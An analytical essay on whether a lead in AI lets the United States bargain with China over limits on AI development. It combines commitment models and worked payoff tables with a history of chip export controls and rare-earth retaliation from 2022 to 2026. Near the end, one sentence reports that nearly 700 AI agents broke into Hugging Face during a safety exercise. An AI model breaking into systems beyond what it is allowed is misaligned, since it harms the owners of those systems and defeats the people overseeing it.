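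Delaney takes the idea from a 1995 paper by James Fearon, and it is why he doubts that a promise could bind a state with a decisive strategic advantage. A state that breaks a treaty normally loses trade and military cooperation, but one with that advantage could ignore those losses. Delaney thinks a rival could accept the leader building superintelligence if the leader could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other countries alone.

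### A larger lead can make an offer less believable

Suppose a bargain has two periods. In the first, the rival pauses its AI programme for six months while the leader carries on, so the lead grows by six months. In the second, the leader has to share the technology it had at the start. That technology is worth 10 to the rival for each month of the original lead, and the leader loses half as much by sharing it.

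If the leader breaks its word, the rival goes back to racing. The leader then loses 90, minus 5 for each month it is ahead by that point, but never less than zero. Its reputation also suffers, and the rival thinks this damage is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100.

With a nine-month lead, the offer is worth 90, and the leader would give up 45 by delivering it. By the second period the leader is 15 months ahead, so it would lose only 15 if the rival returned to the race. The leader will therefore deliver only if breaking the promise would damage its reputation by at least 30, the difference between the two losses. The rival thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the damage would be that large.

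| Lead at the start | Value of the offer, b | Leader's cost of delivering | Leader's loss if the rival races again | Chance of delivery, s | s·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 15 | 45 | 100% | 30 |
| 6 months | 60 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 60 |
| 9 months | 90 | 45 | 15 | 70% | 63 |
| 12 months | 120 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 48 |
| 15 months | 150 | 75 | 0 | 25% | 37.5 |

If the rival loses 50 by pausing, it will accept the offer when the lead is six or nine months and refuse it at the other leads in the table. With a three-month lead, the leader can't offer enough to make up for that loss. With a 12-month lead, the rival refuses because the leader would have too little reason to keep its promise.

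The result depends on how quickly the rival loses its ability to hurt the leader. If the rival's return to the race always hurt the leader by 45, the offer with a 12-month lead would be worth 102 instead of 48. A mutual pause would also help, raising the offer's value to 84, because the lead would not grow during the pause.

### The rival can take the payment and race

The leader could remove the rival's doubts by handing over the technology first, but then it would have to trust the rival. Once the rival has received technology worth 60, it can go back to work and avoid the loss of 50 from stopping.

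Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states might leave an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. He assumes that no technical system can halt a cheater's work, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. He would let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That is towards the short end of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Notice gives the leader time to respond, but the leader still cannot take back the technology it has shared.

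According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state's temptation to leave a treaty depends on how much leaving first would improve its chance of winning the race. With the payoffs in the earlier treaty example, a state should leave only if it would have more than an 83 per cent chance of winning a race that did not end in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 30 per cent instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 95 per cent.

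### Threats need believable promises too

A leader that relies on threats faces a similar problem, because the rival has to believe that giving in will end the pressure. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so. A stronger state can more easily make another demand after the rival gives in.

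In a March 2018 survey experiment, 1,028 Americans were asked to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise China's claim to islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

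On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered their belief in its assurance by about 0.2. Overall, it made them less willing to resist. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 points without weakening belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues warn that extra power could make a target more willing to resist when it already believes the threat. Officials in a real crisis might also react differently from members of the public.

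In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) calls the trade-off between threats and assurances the "assurance dilemma". *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, gives an example from recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. During the 1990s, Iraqi leaders came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever they did. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose to defy the inspectors.

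Pauly recommends three ways to make assurances more believable. The coercer can separate its demands, so that meeting one brings some relief even if others remain in dispute. It can control allies or legislators who might continue the punishment. It can tell the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target reveals nothing new by complying. American and British officials did this with Libya in 2003 by sharing intelligence about its nuclear purchases.

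One of his own cases shows that threats can achieve something without assurances. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. But it moved some of the work underground instead of ending it.

To separate its demands, an AI leader would have to say which chip controls it would lift in return for AI limits alone. If those controls were also meant to slow China's military modernisation, Beijing would have reason to expect them to stay even if it accepted the limits.

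### Instalments and the ability to race again

Exchanging small instalments limits how much either side can lose if the other cheats. Suppose each monthly payment costs the leader 5, and the rival's restraint is worth 8 a month to the leader. Let w be the chance each month that the leader will still need that restraint the following month. If the leader stops paying, it saves 5 now but loses a net 3 in each later month that the deal would have lasted, for an average total of 3w/(1 − w). It should therefore keep paying only if w is at least 62.5 per cent.

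A leader that expects a decisive breakthrough next month may put w lower than that and stop paying. A fixed series of payments can also fail because the leader has no reason to make the last one, which removes its reason to make the one before, and so on back to the first. Cash payments failed this way in the technology-sharing model, while payments in technology were partly self-enforcing.

The rival can also protect itself by keeping its data centres in working order and its researchers employed on permitted projects. Because it could then restart quickly, the leader would have more to lose by cheating, but the rival's own promise would be less convincing.

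### Putting something valuable in other hands

The leader could instead hand over something it would lose by breaking its word. In the two-period example with a 12-month lead, chips held abroad and worth 20 to the leader would raise the chance that the leader delivers from 40 to 60 per cent. The offer would then be worth 72 to the rival, enough to make up for what it would lose by pausing.

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by L. C. R. Patell of the research organisation GovAI and O. E. Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests using computing power as the deposit. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy them. No one would have to decide when to return the deposit, since the United States could use the chips the whole time.

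But a deposit that looks large today could become trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. A leader with overwhelming military power might also take the chips back by force. To stop the host from destroying the chips, though, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The leader would also have to trust the host not to seize the chips without cause.

Joint operation would give each side some control over the technology itself. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can stop it from running by withholding them. The hardware for this may take years to develop, and it would not stop chips the other side had hidden. Each government would also have to accept that the other could switch off its data centres during an unrelated dispute. Joint ownership without such keys is weaker, since the host state can expel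 the foreign staff and keep the machines.

### Guarantors and inspectors

No third party is strong enough to make the United States or China honour a bargain, and each can veto punishment by the UN Security Council. The 2015 Iran agreement got around the veto by having UN sanctions return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But the sanctions could return only against Iran, so when the United States broke its side of the bargain, Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too.

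Inspection can partly replace trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspection would let countries coordinate even if they deeply distrusted one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that relies heavily on inspection. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². The parties would track AI chips and monitor their use, and the United States and China could each check compliance independently.

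The treaty would also stop the leader from using the rival's pause to pull further ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. A leader that wants to keep its advantage would probably resist both.

Inspectors can tell the rival that the leader has cheated, but they can't make the leader deliver what it promised. Their warning is useful only while the rival can still respond. They also can't verify how a future government will behave, which is what a rival most needs to know if the leader may gain a decisive advantage.

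### Can a state show that it won't abuse powerful AI?

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. AI could make the United States so powerful that today's penalties no longer mattered to it, and its intentions could change before it gained that power.

Their ratings depend on whether an aggressive government would be willing to pay for the same signal.

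| Measure | Example | How they rate it |
|---|---|---|
| A promise that is costly to break | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | Useful, but probably not enough alone |
| A cost paid whatever the state does later | Money spent now or over several years | Poor |
| A cost recovered by keeping the promise | Chips held abroad | Among the more promising signals, but untried |
| Making abuse impossible | AI that refuses to help attack other countries | Fully reassuring if it worked and rivals could verify it, which nobody can yet do |

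Spending money is a poor way to make the promise credible, because an aggressive government would also pay to look restrained. It has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, since it could go on to dominate its rivals. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Forfeiting chips worth 50 would not stop a government that expected to gain 200 from domination. If its lead was modest and cheating would gain it only 30, the same chips would be enough.

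In the near term, Patell and Guest would combine several weaker measures, including regular diplomacy, principles of sovereignty in the written rules for how AI systems should behave, and more congressional control over the use of force. The details of that control matter, because one earlier war powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no troops and end sooner.

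More speculatively, the United States could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that disable its own military data centres if it strikes first. An AI that refused to help with an attack might still invent technology that people could use to attack, or help build a successor that wouldn't refuse. Rivals would also need to know that no secret systems existed.

The promise doesn't have to be completely believable. In a simple model in their appendix, a restrained government may turn aggressive with probability p. The rival would lose c in a preventive war and V if it waited and the leader then abused its advantage, so it refrains from war if

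p ≤ c/V

If a rival would lose 20 units from a war and 100 from the leader abusing a decisive advantage, it will accept up to a 20 per cent chance of abuse before choosing war. This assumes the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. If the rival thinks the leader has only a 30 per cent chance of gaining one, it will accept up to a 67 per cent chance that the leader would abuse it. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more achievable than it looks in the hardest case. But a rival that chooses not to start a war may still refuse to stop its own AI programme, which would require much more trust. Even Mazarr, who favours formal pledges of restraint, thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for pledges alone to be enough.

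### Do elections make offers less credible?

In *The trouble with carrots*, Drezner (1999) argues that states prefer inducements to other tools only in very special circumstances. Two of the obstacles he examines are the difficulty of arranging and enforcing an exchange, and the expectation of future conflict, which makes a state reluctant to strengthen an adversary. Both are severe between the United States and China.

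He also examines whether democracy affects the use and success of inducements. In principle, democracy could make promises more credible, because they are debated in public and a legislature that has approved a bargain can make it harder to abandon. But voters can also replace the government that made the promise with one that campaigned against it. Donald Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement that Barack Obama's government had negotiated, and the United States has changed its rules on selling AI chips to China several times.

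Ratifying the promise as a treaty would give a rival only limited assurance. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate again. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A law authorising payments or technology transfers would be harder for a president to reverse alone, though Congress could still repeal it.

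Autocracies break promises too. Nikita Khrushchev was in power both when the Soviet Union offered China a sample atomic bomb and when it withdrew the offer. An autocrat may stay in office longer, but fewer institutions can stop him from changing his mind. The evidence here does not show democracies are less reliable in general, but a rival has good reason to doubt an American promise that must survive several elections.

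Suppose each presidential election has a 30 per cent chance of producing a government that cancels the deal. A benefit of 100 due after three elections is worth only about 34 to the rival. If the United States delivers a quarter of the benefit before the first election and another quarter after each of the three elections, it is worth about 63. A benefit delivered in full before the first election is worth the full 100, but the rival could then break its own promise during the rest of the agreement.

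## What have AI chips achieved as threat and as reward?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted AI chip exports to China, but has also licensed and sold some chips, while staying several months ahead in AI models. This is the closest thing to a real test of what a modest lead can obtain. The controls have probably slowed China, but China is not known to have limited its AI development in response, and Beijing has turned down most of the chips Washington allowed it to buy. China had the clearest success with pressure, which it applied through minerals.

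Most of the bargaining has been over chips from the American company Nvidia. The H20 is a weak chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, the H200 is much stronger, and the Blackwell generation is stronger still.

| Date | Step | Demand, threat or offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | No demand; meant to slow military modernisation | Chinese firms lost legal access to the best chips and looked for other routes |
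| December 2024 | US widens its controls; China bans some mineral exports to the US | Chinese retaliation | Both sets of controls stayed |
| April to July 2025 | US restricts the H20, then relents | Lifting the restriction became part of a trade deal | China approved more rare-earth exports |
| October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls | Pressure over tariffs and technology curbs | A truce that eased both |
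| December 2025 | US permits H200 sales | A sale, with no terms about AI | Few sales |
| November 2026 | US restricts Chinese use of chips in third countries | No demand; meant to close a loophole | China threatened countermeasures |

### Slowing a rival or bargaining with it

The US export controls on chips of October 2022 were meant to counter China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A year later the US Commerce Department tightened them to cover weaker chips and to stop buyers from getting chips through other countries. Because Washington did not name anything China could do to get the controls lifted, they were closer to brute force than to compellence. They worked to the extent that Chinese firms could not find replacements.

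A control has to stay in force to slow a rival, but a leader who wants to use it to win a concession has to offer to lift it, so the rival must believe that the leader wants the concession more than the delay. This makes it awkward to use one control for both purposes. A government that calls a chip too dangerous to sell will have trouble persuading its rival that it would sell the chip in return for a concession. If it then does sell, the allies it asked to help enforce the ban may wonder how dangerous the chip was.

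China made its first large countermove in December 2024. The day after the Biden administration added more than 140 Chinese entities to a trade blacklist, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and munitions. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025) records that four Chinese industry associations also urged companies to be cautious about buying American chips, advice that became important later, when Washington wanted to sell chips to China.

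### How rare earths changed the bargaining

In April 2025 President Trump's new tariffs set off a series of increases that raised some duties to 145 per cent. China put export controls on seven rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, motors and weapons. The same month Washington began requiring licences for the H20, on the grounds that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In May it restricted sales of chip-design software.

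Over the summer the two governments undid much of this. China approved more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted the software restriction in early July. Later that month the US government told Nvidia it could sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to the deal on rare-earth magnets, although the administration also wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology.

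By July China couldn't count on getting the H20 back, so lifting the ban was a reward by Baldwin's measure. But compared with March, China had gained nothing, and it had learned that Washington could cut off the supply at short notice. The United States had likewise regained access to rare earths that it used to buy freely.

A second round began that autumn when the United States extended its blacklist to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. China widened its rare-earth controls in October, and Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi Jinping then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year and soon suspended its 2024 minerals ban too. The United States suspended the subsidiary rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

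The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) judges that Chinese export controls helped push Washington to back down. If so, China compelled the United States despite being behind in AI. China had some of the advantages Schelling looked for. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, it could tighten or relax its controls one shipment at a time, and it wanted things that Washington could do quickly and visibly. It could also resume the pressure later, which is why the truce suspended the controls rather than abolishing them.

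A tacit bargain grew out of Busan. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes it as Washington holding off on new technology restrictions while China allowed critical mineral exports. But American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and China's Commerce Ministry later accused one American regulator of introducing more than 20 measures against China since the truce.

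China's advantage may not last either. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports Trump's November 2026 claim that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. That looks optimistic, but the United States can catch up in minerals with time, just as a rival can in AI, and China can expect to get less for its minerals as that time runs out.

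### Why did China turn down the H200?

Just after the Busan meeting, Trump said he would keep Nvidia's most advanced chips for the United States. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. He did not ask China to limit its AI development in return, so the decision was a commercial opening rather than an inducement to settle.

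Few sales followed. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted sales that the US government had licensed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chip industry.

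China refused the chips despite being short of computing power. Beijing had given one reason in 2025, when it warned state-linked firms against Nvidia products over national security and steered them towards Huawei, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. Beijing probably also feared becoming dependent on American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, tries to reassure Congress by arguing that selling chips to China will make it rely on American technology, while a ban would push it to build its own, and Chinese officials can see that argument too.

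A government might refuse a better chip because the supply could be cut off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American chips are worth 100 a year to China. Chinese chips are worth 50 in their first year and gain 20 each year, but only while they are getting orders. Over five years, American chips are worth 500 if the supply lasts, and Chinese chips are worth 450. If Washington cuts off the supply after two years, China has to start on its own chips late, and the total falls to 410 (200 + 50 + 70 + 90). Buying American is worthwhile only if China thinks the supply is at least 44 per cent likely to last.

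An individual AI company would see this differently, because it gets a chip worth 100 instead of 50 this year and its own order barely affects how fast Huawei improves. That would explain why Chinese companies kept seeking American chips while their government discouraged official purchases.

Permission to buy H200s was not much of a reward for the many Chinese AI companies that already had access to better chips. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that, according to former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwells. China can't legally buy those chips, but its companies could rent them in other countries or obtain smuggled ones. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place.

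Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwells, since rushing to buy H200s would have weakened its case for getting them. The sources do not show how much each motive mattered.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted the rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it provides a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later starts providing that much computing power to such a company. The threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia,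 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, because Washington thinks smugglers use those countries.

The rule could hurt China. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent. If the rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, China would have roughly two-thirds of the forecast amount. The actual loss will depend on enforcement. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* says the restrictions have already reportedly slowed some Chinese models and that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips. The rule may therefore be hastening the independence that Huang warned about.

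#### Was it a threat?

The Commerce Department said that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, which makes the rule another attempt to slow China. Some suspect another motive because of the rule's timing. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before meeting Chinese leaders, but also that the department was under pressure at home over claims that it had ignored smuggling. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blames American domestic politics, along with rivalry between departments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which fits his account.

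The rule leaves room for bargaining. Data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days to get licences, and officials will decide applications case by case, so Washington could be generous or strict depending on what China does. But Washington has not publicly said what it would want in return, so Beijing has no demand to meet.

#### Has China retaliated?

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed. It also promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

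As of 4 December, Beijing does not appear to have carried out that threat. On 24 November it instead extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, described this as "continued goodwill and flexibility". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund was more guarded, telling VOA (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that China had suspended only the restrictions specific to the United States, and that its general licensing requirements and ban on sales to the American military remained.

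At the end of November China announced worldwide export controls on some advanced robots and their parts. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports national security as the official reason and doesn't link the controls to the chip rule. The next day the Commerce Ministry again complained that Washington was trying to suppress Chinese AI. On 4 December the Foreign Ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain".

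Beijing had responded much faster in August. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) describes how it answered American restrictions on cotton, drones and robots with several countermeasures at once, including tighter controls on drone parts. Those steps did not threaten the truce, but bringing back the minerals or rare-earth controls probably would.

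Analysts explain the restraint in different ways. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China badly needs to stop further export controls and that Trump is "Xi's best option" for doing so. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks both presidents wanted to strengthen their personal ties before a more hostile Congress took office in January. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but did not expect America to change its basic choice to compete with China.

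If Garcia Herrero is right, the prospect of more controls deterred China from retaliating. That would be an achievement for American pressure, but a smaller one than compelling China to accept limits on AI. Beijing may also be waiting. The trade truce expires on 10 January and the 90 days run out in mid-February, so Beijing has little reason to use its strongest weapon before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

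### What is a Blackwell worth in two or three years?

During his visit to Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that the United States might eventually let China have Blackwell chips. He said he would allow the sales in two or three years "because they'll have something else". The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* adds that he called the H200 and similar chips "semi-obsolete" and expected Blackwells to be obsolete in another year.

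Waiting that long would remove much of the chips' value. The table values them like the earlier head starts, at 100 a year until China can make equally good ones, discounted at 5 per cent.

| When China can make an equal chip | Sales start now | Sales start in two years | Sales start in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 279 | 88 | 0 |
| In 5 years | 442 | 252 | 164 |
| In 8 years | 659 | 469 | 381 |

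The offer keeps more of its value if China's chip industry is far behind. Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind", while Huang wants to sell partly because he expects Chinese competitors to improve quickly. The table assumes that a Blackwell will be as useful in 2029 as it is today, but Trump would allow the sales because it will be less useful by then. If a Blackwell's annual value halves before sales begin, the 252 in the middle row falls to 126.

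China would also have to trust that an American promise would survive a change of president. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about two months after his two-year date and well before his three-year one. If Beijing saw only an even chance that his successor would allow the sales, the 164 would fall to 82 for a three-year wait.

Trump's remark has another drawback for anyone hoping to use Blackwells as an inducement, because he attached no condition to it. If Beijing believed him, a later offer of the chips in exchange for AI limits would bring it only earlier delivery.

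The AI Overwatch Act, which its sponsors hoped in November to include in the annual defence bill, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. That would make the denial of chips more believable, but the president could not trade them for anything before about mid-2028 unless Congress changed the law.

### What did the summits agree on AI?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology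 policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also promised an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "strategic stability".

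The chip controls probably explain little of this. The September agreements came two months before the new rule. The November pledge came three days after it, but Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending that principle was a small concession for Beijing, especially since outsiders would struggle to check whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation. There is no report that Washington relaxed a chip control in exchange, and Bessent said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

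Common interest is the simplest explanation. Neither government wants an AI system to start a war by accident, and recent events had made such accidents easier to imagine. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. An incident channel helps both sides without requiring either to slow down. In the earlier inequality, c was close to zero, so China needed neither a threat nor a payment to agree.

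Leverage may still have helped indirectly. If Beijing was being agreeable in order to prevent more export controls, it had an extra reason to give Trump something he could present as a success. The tacit bargain may have eased the September talks in the same way, but neither effect produced a limit on AI development.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship can now support. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That resembles the technology-sharing model, in which a rival only one discovery behind prefers to race. His view counts against the idea that any modest lead is enough to get a rival to settle, although nobody offered China enough in 2026 to test what it would accept.

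### How far do the lessons carry over to an AI settlement?

Much of the bargaining power in these disputes came from control of supply chains rather than from better AI. Washington could withhold Nvidia's chips even if Chinese models caught up with American ones, and China used its control of minerals to get its way in 2025. A government that widened its lead in models from six months to 12 would not automatically gain anything new to withhold or sell. These disputes are therefore better evidence about control of supply chains than about the size of an AI lead.

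The concessions were also small compared with a ceiling on advanced AI. In 2026 the two governments were discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods. Either could restore a tariff if the other cheated, but a country that had paused its AI development for a year could not recover the lost time. Customs officers can count chips and tonnes of gallium at a border, but inspectors would find secret research much harder to detect.

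Several disputes were also under discussion, including farm trade, illegal drugs and Taiwan. When China extended its minerals suspension, it may have been responding to the summit, the tariff talks, the fear of more chip controls or the return of Huang, an opponent of strict controls whom Nvidia had reinstated the day before. With so many possible causes, this case can't show what chips alone would achieve.

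Washington has not publicly offered China chips in return for a limit on Chinese AI, or threatened a specific penalty if China refused such a limit. China's refusal of the H200 was therefore not a refusal to settle, and its acceptance of an incident channel doesn't show that it would accept anything more demanding. But the disputes over chips may make China less likely to accept a future offer. Beijing has seen Washington withdraw the H20, restore it within months, and then add new restrictions during a truce, so it would have reason to want any chips delivered before it gave up something it could not quickly recover.
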